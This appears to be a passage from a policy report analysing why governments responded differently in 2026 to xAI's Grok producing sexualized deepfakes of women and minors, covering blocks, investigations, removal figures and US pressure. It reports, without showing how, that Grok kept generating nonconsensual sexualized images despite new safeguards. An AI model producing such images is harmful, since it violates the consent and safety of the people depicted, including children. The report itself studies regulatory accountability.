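In the same week, Canada's privacy commissioner found the safeguards insufficient even after the changes, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026). The companies disputed this. xAI refused to suspend Grok Imagine but promised quarterly reports and independent audits until it had fully resolved the problem, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. The companies had also set up a process for anticipating privacy problems in new image tools, according to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*.

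The audits could be valuable because almost everything known about Grok's safeguards comes from the companies or from outsiders making small numbers of requests. An auditor with access to xAI's records could measure how often Grok refuses and whether that rate changes after an update.

When Oregon and Virginia sued in November, X said it had "acted promptly" to tighten Grok Imagine's protections. Harrison Dupré (2026) objects in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that the companies took weeks to get the situation under control. X said the protections were designed to refuse "explicit images of minors or real people", wording that may not cover a bikini picture.

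### What removal counts cannot show

X Brasil said in its letter of 27 January that X had removed 5,300 posts and suspended 730 accounts. The figures for India from two weeks earlier were similar in size, with about 3,500 items blocked and more than 600 accounts deleted. It is unclear whether either set covers one country or the whole platform, so some posts may be counted in both.

If the Brazilian figure is a worldwide total, it equals about 0.3 percent of the 1.8 million sexualized images of women that Conger and colleagues estimated. Over 24 hours in early January, the researcher Genevieve Oh measured roughly 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour. At that rate, X would have removed less than an hour's output. If the figure covers only Brazil, its share is unknown because there is no estimate for Brazil alone.

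A higher number of removals would not necessarily be better news, because X might remove more posts if its staff are searching harder or if Grok is making more of them. The counts also omit how long each picture stayed up, so one removed after three weeks counts the same as one removed after three minutes. The Brazilian authorities therefore demanded response times and the criteria X used, as well as totals.

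xAI's reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children show how little a count can mean. The company reports AI-made CSAM to the center, but Harrison Dupré writes that more than 90 percent of its reports lacked the information needed to make them useful.

### Whether any one government can take credit

It is very difficult to credit any single government with X's changes because several had acted shortly before each one. Before X introduced filters on 4 January, India and Malaysia had contacted the company, and French ministers had gone to prosecutors. X imposed its limit on 9 January, two days after India's extended deadline, one day after the European Commission ordered it to keep documents, and on the same day as Ofcom's deadline and Japan's request. Three US senators had also urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, and removal could have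 cost the company more than many fines.

Indonesia and Malaysia can be credited somewhat more with X's rules of 14 January because they had blocked Grok, but by then X also faced new investigations in Britain and California.

Brazil's joint recommendation probably did not prompt X's worldwide block, although both are dated 20 January. ANPD's inspectors signed the note behind the recommendation after 2:30 that afternoon, and X could hardly have built and released a worldwide block in the rest of the day. When MPF, Senacon and ANPD wrote that X's measures had failed ANPD's tests, they were describing the older safeguards. Earlier Brazilian complaints may have helped, but so may California's cease-and-desist letter or the Philippine block, both of 16 January. The companies' lawyers dated the measures to "at least" 20 January, so some may be older.

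National law clearly influenced the geoblock, whose terms depend on what each country prohibits. The quarterly reports and audits plainly resulted from the Canadian investigation, since xAI promised them in response to the commissioner's recommendations. The best evidence of what prompted the worldwide changes would be X's internal messages from January, which the European Commission ordered the company to keep.

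## Why the responses differed

The table lists the first formal step that ten national governments and the European Union each took over Grok's images, and what had resulted by early December 2026.

| Government | First formal act | Body | Legal basis | Penalty available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **France** | 2 January: report to prosecutors | Ministers, then the Paris prosecutor | Criminal law | Criminal conviction | Still investigating |
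| **India** | 2 January: notice | MeitY | IT Act and IT Rules | Prosecution without immunity | X reportedly blocked 3,500 items and kept its immunity |
| **Malaysia** | 3 January: letters to X and xAI | MCMC | Communications and Multimedia Act | Block or lawsuit | Blocked Grok from 11 to 23 January |
| **Britain** | 5 January: demand for an explanation | Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue; block through a court | Still investigating |
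| **European Union** | 8 January: order to keep documents | European Commission | Digital Services Act | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Still investigating |
| **Japan** | 9 January: request | Cabinet Office | None needed | None | No reply after a week; outcome unclear |
| **Indonesia** | 10 January: block | Komdigi | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 | Block | Restored access on 1 February, with conditions |
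| **Canada** | 15 January: wider investigation | Privacy commissioner | Private-sector privacy law | None without a court | Found in June that both companies broke the law |
| **Philippines** | 16 January: block | DICT and the telecoms regulator | Child pornography and cybercrime laws | Block | Restored access on 21 January |
| **Brazil** | 20 January: recommendation | ANPD, MPF and Senacon | Data protection, consumer and internet laws | Fines or suspension | Order on 11 February; no reported fine |
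| **Australia** | By 26 January: request for information | eSafety Commissioner | Online Safety Act | Civil penalties | No reported penalty |

Figueiredo, Santiago and Brandstätter wrote on 16 January 2026, in *X’s Grok deepfake controversy exposes fragmented global online safety enforcement*, that national laws were shaping the different approaches and that national political concerns were driving enforcement in many cases. The political concerns are harder to establish than the laws, which are public, because governments seldom say why they chose one measure over another. Most claims about their motives come from commentators.

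### Powers at hand

If legal powers explain the differences, governments that could block Grok within a day will have blocked it, and the others will have written letters or investigated.

The difference between Britain's and Malaysia's responses seems to reflect their regulators' powers. Both regulators contacted X in the first days of January and had its replies by the 9th. Malaysia's MCMC, which could impose a block without going to court, did so on the 11th. Britain's Ofcom opened an investigation on the 12th.

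Ofcom would have needed a court order to have X blocked. When it opened its investigation, Ofcom said a court could order internet providers to block a site, or payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with it, only if this was proportionate and would prevent significant harm to people in Britain. Three weeks later, Ofcom said it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression.

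British courts can also make interim orders, but these are not much quicker to get. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee in October that to get one, Ofcom must show that a company is probably breaking the law, which takes about as much evidence as a full order (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Ofcom can also start the process only while the breach continues, so after X announced new limits on 14 January, Ofcom would have had to prove that they were not working. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order a company to take urgent steps before an investigation ends.

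Japan and Brazil both began by sending X a document it could legally ignore, and neither got a satisfactory answer. Brazil's ANPD and Senacon then issued an order backed by daily fines. Japan's Cabinet Office could not threaten fines, so it could only have followed its request with more guidance.

India and Indonesia are harder to explain this way. Section 69A of India's IT Act allows blocking orders on grounds such as national security and public order, but not for obscenity. But the Indian government has found other ways to block explicit sites. In July 2025 its broadcasting ministry told internet providers to disable 25 streaming apps and websites over obscene content. The government could probably have blocked Grok too, but it sent a notice instead.

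The European Commission could also have ordered interim measures, a stronger step than any it is known to have taken. Japan and Canada did not block Grok because they lacked the power to do so, but India and the Commission had stronger powers that they did not use.

Some commentators cite experience with blocking services as well as legal powers. In *Grok*, a commentary for a Singapore research institute, Trajano (2026) argues that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had the legal and practical means to act quickly because they had blocked services before, over pornography, gambling and illegal sales. Indonesia's blocks of PayPal and Steam in 2022 support this. Trajano prefers this explanation to religious conservatism because other religious societies faced similar harms but acted less aggressively against Grok.

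Mohamed Shareef, a former government minister in the Maldives, gives religion a little more weight. In *What Indonesia and Malaysia's Grok ban teaches Small States*, he notes that Indonesia and Malaysia are Muslim-majority countries whose anti-pornography laws gave regulators extra grounds to act. He also thinks both are large enough markets to get a platform's attention.

Neither inexperience with blocking nor a small market explains why India sent X a notice rather than block Grok. India's government has often blocked websites and apps, including TikTok in 2020, and the country has a much larger population than Indonesia.

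### Ministers, regulators and prosecutors

A minister can respond to public anger within days. An independent regulator usually has to collect evidence and hear from the company first, a prosecutor has to prove a crime, and a single lawmaker can only ask others to act. One might therefore expect the toughest early measures to come from ministers.

In Indonesia and the Philippines, government ministries blocked Grok themselves. Malaysia's block came from a regulator, but Fahmi, the communications minister, said he had ordered it. In Britain, Kendall, the technology secretary, wanted a result without "months and months" of delay. Ofcom, the regulator, replied in effect that such investigations typically take months because a decision must be fair to survive a challenge.

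Canada is an exception. Its ministers ruled out banning X and preferred to change the criminal law, while the independent privacy commissioner widened his investigation.

Japan and Brazil do not fit either. Japan's demand came from the office of a minister, Onoda, and was the mildest of any government that asked X to change Grok. Brazil's order came from ANPD, an independent agency, together with a secretariat in the justice ministry.

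Strong language from a politician was a poor predictor of what a government would do. Germany's media minister, Wolfram Weimer, warned of the "industrialisation of sexual harassment", Carrier Management reported, but he was calling on the European Commission to take legal steps. Much like Erika Hilton in Brazil, he could say what measure he wanted but needed someone else to take it.

The type of authority affected how long a government took to finish more than how soon it reacted. Ofcom contacted X only three days after India's ministry did, and before Indonesia's ministry had acted publicly. By December, Indonesia had long since restored access to Grok, while Ofcom was still investigating.

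This explanation is hard to separate from differences in legal powers. Indonesia's regulation lets a minister cut off a service, while Britain's law leaves that decision to a court. A British minister with Indonesian powers might have blocked Grok in the first week, but there is no such case to test this.

### What each law prohibits

Governments that relied on obscenity laws could be expected to move fastest, because an official can judge whether a picture is obscene by looking at it. Proving that a woman did not consent usually requires knowing who she is or examining how the company obtained her agreement. A case about personal data requires evidence of how Grok processed the photograph, and a case about risk assessment requires the company's documents.

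Governments that relied mainly on rules against obscene or pornographic material generally acted faster than those that considered consent or risk assessment. India, Malaysia and Indonesia, which relied mainly on such rules, had all acted by 11 January. Canada's commissioner, who asked about consent, published his findings in June. Britain and the EU, whose cases include risk assessment, had reached no decision after more than ten months.

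India and Indonesia objected to much the same thing but took different measures. Brazil and Canada both applied data protection law, but inspectors at Brazil's ANPD reached their conclusions within two weeks. Their note was preliminary, while the Canadian findings came from a full investigation, so the comparison somewhat overstates Brazil's speed. Brazil's response still shows that an authority can make a demand about personal data before completing a case.

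The EU's case might also have been quicker than it looks. According to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), X had already produced three annual risk reports under the DSA, none of which mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

The Commission could see without new evidence that Grok was missing from those reports, but it had to decide whether Grok belonged in them. Vergnolle argues that Grok did belong, because it is either part of X's own service or a system related to it. X could dispute that, and the Commission must also prove that X was responsible for any failure to reduce the risks.

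The Commission's procedure is slow even when the subject is less contentious. It opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, but the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a preliminary finding about scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026, more than two and a half years later. Meta can still reply before any fine. By that standard, the Grok case, which opened in late January, was not unusually slow as of early December.

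Differences in the law are more visible in what authorities asked X to do: India's demand was about nudity, and Brazil's was about consent.

### Earlier conflicts with X

Brazil had already shown it was willing to cut off X. On 30 August 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, ordered X suspended nationwide. Musk had refused to obey orders to suspend accounts, and X had closed its Brazilian office, which left it without a legal representative there. Anyone who used a VPN to reach X risked a fine of 50,000 reais a day. X eventually suspended the accounts, appointed a representative and paid 28.6 million reais in fines, and Moraes let it return on 8 October.

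Past conflict with X does not appear to have made governments harsher. Brazil never blocked Grok, and its first formal action came after those of at least nine of the other ten governments in the table. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines did block Grok, though none of them had ever had a dispute with X on the scale of Brazil's.

Brazil's restraint has a legal reason. In 2024 Moraes was enforcing orders that X had already disobeyed, but in January 2026 the Brazilian authorities had not yet given X an order about Grok's images.

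The 2024 suspension may also have made it safer for Brazil's authorities to start with a recommendation, because X knew that Brazil would carry out a threat. This is a guess, since the authorities did not give this as a reason, and X's reply was inadequate despite the earlier suspension.

India had its own disputes with X, including the lawsuit over removal demands that X lost in September 2025 and then appealed. But Sinha found the ministry more measured in January than in earlier disputes, which suggests it wasn't acting on a grudge.

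MeitY's threat to X's immunity was a standard one, so it does not show hostility to X in particular either. *India tells Meta* (Singh, 2026) reports that the ministry later made the same threat to Meta, while its officials described their talks with the company as an effort to make practical improvements rather than a confrontation.

X had appealed against its 120 million euro EU fine and ignored demands for more content moderation, according to Clara Riedenstein, a technology policy analyst writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank. That experience could have led the European Commission to conclude that X needed firmer treatment, or that another fine would achieve little. Without evidence from inside the Commission, it explains little about the EU's response.

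### Fear of American retaliation

The United States explicitly threatened Britain. On 13 January Sarah Rogers, the US undersecretary of state for public diplomacy, told GB News that "nothing is off the table" if Britain banned X. The Washington Examiner's *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban of Musk's X*, citing the Telegraph, reported that the State Department was considering travel bans on British officials. WPTV quoted Rogers as saying that the United States would use a "full range of tools" to protect free speech.

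European officials had reason to take this seriously. In December the United States had barred five Europeans from entry, accusing them of pressing technology companies to censor American views, and the State Department had told some embassies to lobby against parts of the DSA, Nolan reported. One of the five was Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, the group behind the estimate of 3 million sexualized images.

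If fear of retaliation explains the responses, governments that depended heavily on American trade or defence should have been gentle with X, especially after Rogers spoke. The timing of Britain's response counts against this explanation, because Ofcom opened its investigation the day before her interview and continued it afterwards. Ofcom also needed a court order to block X, regardless of the American position. Ministers may have talked less about a ban because of her warning, or because X announced new limits the next day.

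Rogers objected to a ban on X, but the British and American governments did not disagree about the images themselves. David Lammy, a senior British minister, said JD Vance, the American vice president, had agreed with him that sexualized deepfakes were "entirely unacceptable". A demand that Grok stop undressing people in images might have caused much less trouble, and was closer to what most governments wanted.

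Some accounts obscure this difference. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok but left X available, and Britain blocked neither. However, Nolan wrote that Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked X, and Trajano referred to Britain's "banning of Grok". Readers could wrongly conclude from these mistakes that Britain and Malaysia had both defied the United States by blocking X.

Commentators have argued most directly in India's case that American power mattered. Sinha connects the ministry's measured tone with the Trump administration's opposition to regulating content and AI, and with Musk's political connections. In January, many Indian exports faced American tariffs of 50 percent, and the two governments were negotiating a trade agreement. Sinha's explanation is plausible, but it rests on the ministry's tone. No published document shows that the ministry softened its demands to please Washington.

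Indonesia and Malaysia weaken the argument. Malaysia had signed a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025, and Indonesia was still completing one. Both blocked Grok even with a trade deal at stake. Perhaps they judged that blocking a chatbot was less provocative than blocking X, but India could have made the same judgment.

In 2025 President Trump imposed heavy tariffs on Brazilian goods, partly in retaliation for Brazilian court orders to American social networks. Brazilian authorities still issued their order to X in February 2026. They may have been less afraid of retaliation because the United States had already acted, or they may not have considered it at all.

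American pressure on the EU continued through the year. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reported that the US government said in September it would join Musk's attempt to overturn the 120 million euro fine. In early December Vergnolle described the pressure on European regulators to scale back enforcement of the DSA as "intense". The pressure evidently did not stop the Commission from investigating X over Grok or issuing its finding against Meta. It could have slowed the Grok case, but the Commission usually moves so slowly that outsiders cannot tell.

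### Washington's own inaction

The US federal government did very little about the images. By 16 January no federal regulatory agency had responded officially, according to Hendrix and Jahangir. The Justice Department said it would prosecute people who made or possessed AI-generated CSAM, but apparently did not mention Grok or xAI. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who sponsored the Take It Down Act, said the images violated that law and that there should be guardrails.

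The responses differed partly for legal reasons. In the United States, the Take It Down Act did not require platforms to remove reported images until May 2026, and the First Amendment protects a good deal of offensive speech. An American agency therefore had more reason to be cautious than Indonesia's ministry did, even if a law against bikini deepfakes might survive in court.

The Federal Trade Commission did have another possible way to act against X. In 2025 it had settled a case against Pornhub's owner, which it accused of failing to moderate child sexual abuse material as promised. DiResta and Szóka (2026) suggested in *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability* that it could bring a similar case against X, whose rules promise "zero tolerance" of child sexual exploitation and prohibit nonconsensual intimate images. They thought judges should be sceptical of a broader claim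 that hosting any such image is an unfair business practice, because companies might then have to scan everything users post.

The other explanation commentators give is politics. DiResta and Szóka argue that Republicans who usually campaign for children's safety kept quiet because they feared being called censors and did not want to alienate Musk, a major donor. This is a reasonable inference from who stayed silent, but they cite no lawmaker who admitted it, and Cruz did speak up.

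Federal agencies meanwhile continued to adopt Grok. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) reports that the Energy Department was testing it at Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that works on nuclear weapons, before finishing its own risk assessment. Shortly after the scandal, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would run on both classified and unclassified military networks. Branch works for Public Citizen, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and calls this an abdication of oversight.

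State officials were less hesitant than federal agencies, and California investigated xAI. The First Amendment applies to California too, so the Constitution alone cannot explain the federal agencies' silence.

### Before and after 14 January

A government that had not yet acted when X announced its new limits on 14 January could reasonably have waited to see whether they worked. If timing mattered, measures taken after that date should have been milder than earlier ones.

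The responses that came after X's announcement were often tougher. They included the Philippine block, the EU's formal investigation, the French search of X's offices and Brazil's order. Japan made its request before the announcement, so the announcement cannot explain why the request was so mild.

A block is meant to stop continuing harm, so it is hard to justify once the harm has stopped. An investigation of past conduct can still be justified, because if X failed to assess the risks before it let Grok edit photographs, changing Grok in January did not undo that failure. Ofcom could therefore welcome X's changes and still continue its investigation.

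The length of the blocks does show some effect of timing. Indonesia acted first and kept its block for 22 days, Malaysia followed a day later and kept its block for 12, and the Philippines acted last and kept its block for five. By the time the Philippines blocked Grok, X already had new restrictions to offer. Three cases are too few to rule out other reasons for the difference, such as Indonesia's demand that X register Grok with the ministry.

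ANPD's own tests gave Brazil another reason not to be satisfied by the announcement. Most governments had only X's word that the new limits worked, so they had less reason to take a tougher step.

### Why no joint action followed

The Global Online Safety Regulators Network was the obvious body to organize a joint response. Regulators from several countries use it to share information and try to make their approaches consistent. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, chaired it in January.

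Jahangir reports that the network did publish a position paper that month, but it was about age assurance, meaning ways for a platform to find out whether a user is a child. The paper called for checks that are accurate, respect privacy, suit the user's age and can be enforced. Such checks can keep children from seeing pornography, but they don't protect a woman whose photograph an adult gives to Grok.

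The members could not impose a joint penalty, because each regulator would have had to prove a breach of its own country's law. Ofcom told Jahangir that members continued to cooperate, but that national law and limits on sharing information affected how far they could coordinate. For instance, if Ofcom obtained X's internal documents under British law, it might not be free to pass them to Australia.

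The laws also differed in scope. Ofcom could investigate what @Grok posted on X but not the images people made on Grok's separate website, while Canada's privacy commissioner could examine both. Ofcom also stressed that British law protects people in Britain and does not require a platform to restrict what people elsewhere see. A successful British case might therefore have left Grok unchanged in other countries.

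Many of the authorities that acted, including ministries, prosecutors and data protection agencies, were not online safety regulators. A network of such regulators could not have spoken for them even if all its members had agreed.

Its paper on age checks warned companies against "regulatory forum shopping", or exploiting gaps between jurisdictions, and the Grok case had many such gaps.

The EU came closest to joint action because its member countries had already agreed on one law and one authority to enforce it against the largest platforms. Coimisiún na Meán said it was working through that authority, the European Commission, whose case covers X's conduct in all 27 countries.

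Several commentators wanted similar arrangements elsewhere. Trajano urged the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to agree on minimum safeguards, since separate bans might push harmful images towards countries with weaker rules. Shareef wanted small island states to act together because none is a big enough market to worry X on its own. *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued for international rules on AI. Grok posted most of its sexualized images within two weeks, far less time than it takes to negotiate such agreements.

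Riedenstein argues in an article for CEPA that governments often make technology companies back down by acting in parallel, but struggle when they act alone. She contrasts X's quick changes to Grok with its defiance of the EU's €120 million fine. Her other examples include the Cambridge Analytica scandal, after which parliamentarians from nine countries questioned Facebook together and regulators in several countries fined it.

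The dates of X's first changes are consistent with her argument, since several governments had acted before each one. DiResta and Szóka also credit foreign regulators and sustained public anger rather than American law enforcement. But they all infer X's motives from the order of events, and governments were not the only source of pressure on the company.

Riedenstein's statement that Grok "surrendered" also goes too far, because Reuters reporters could still get sexualized pictures of one another from it in late January. Parallel pressure quickly produced an announcement, but X decided what to announce. A joint demand could have specified one standard for every country, including whether a bikini picture counted. Without such a demand, X could tie part of its restrictions to what each country's law already prohibited.
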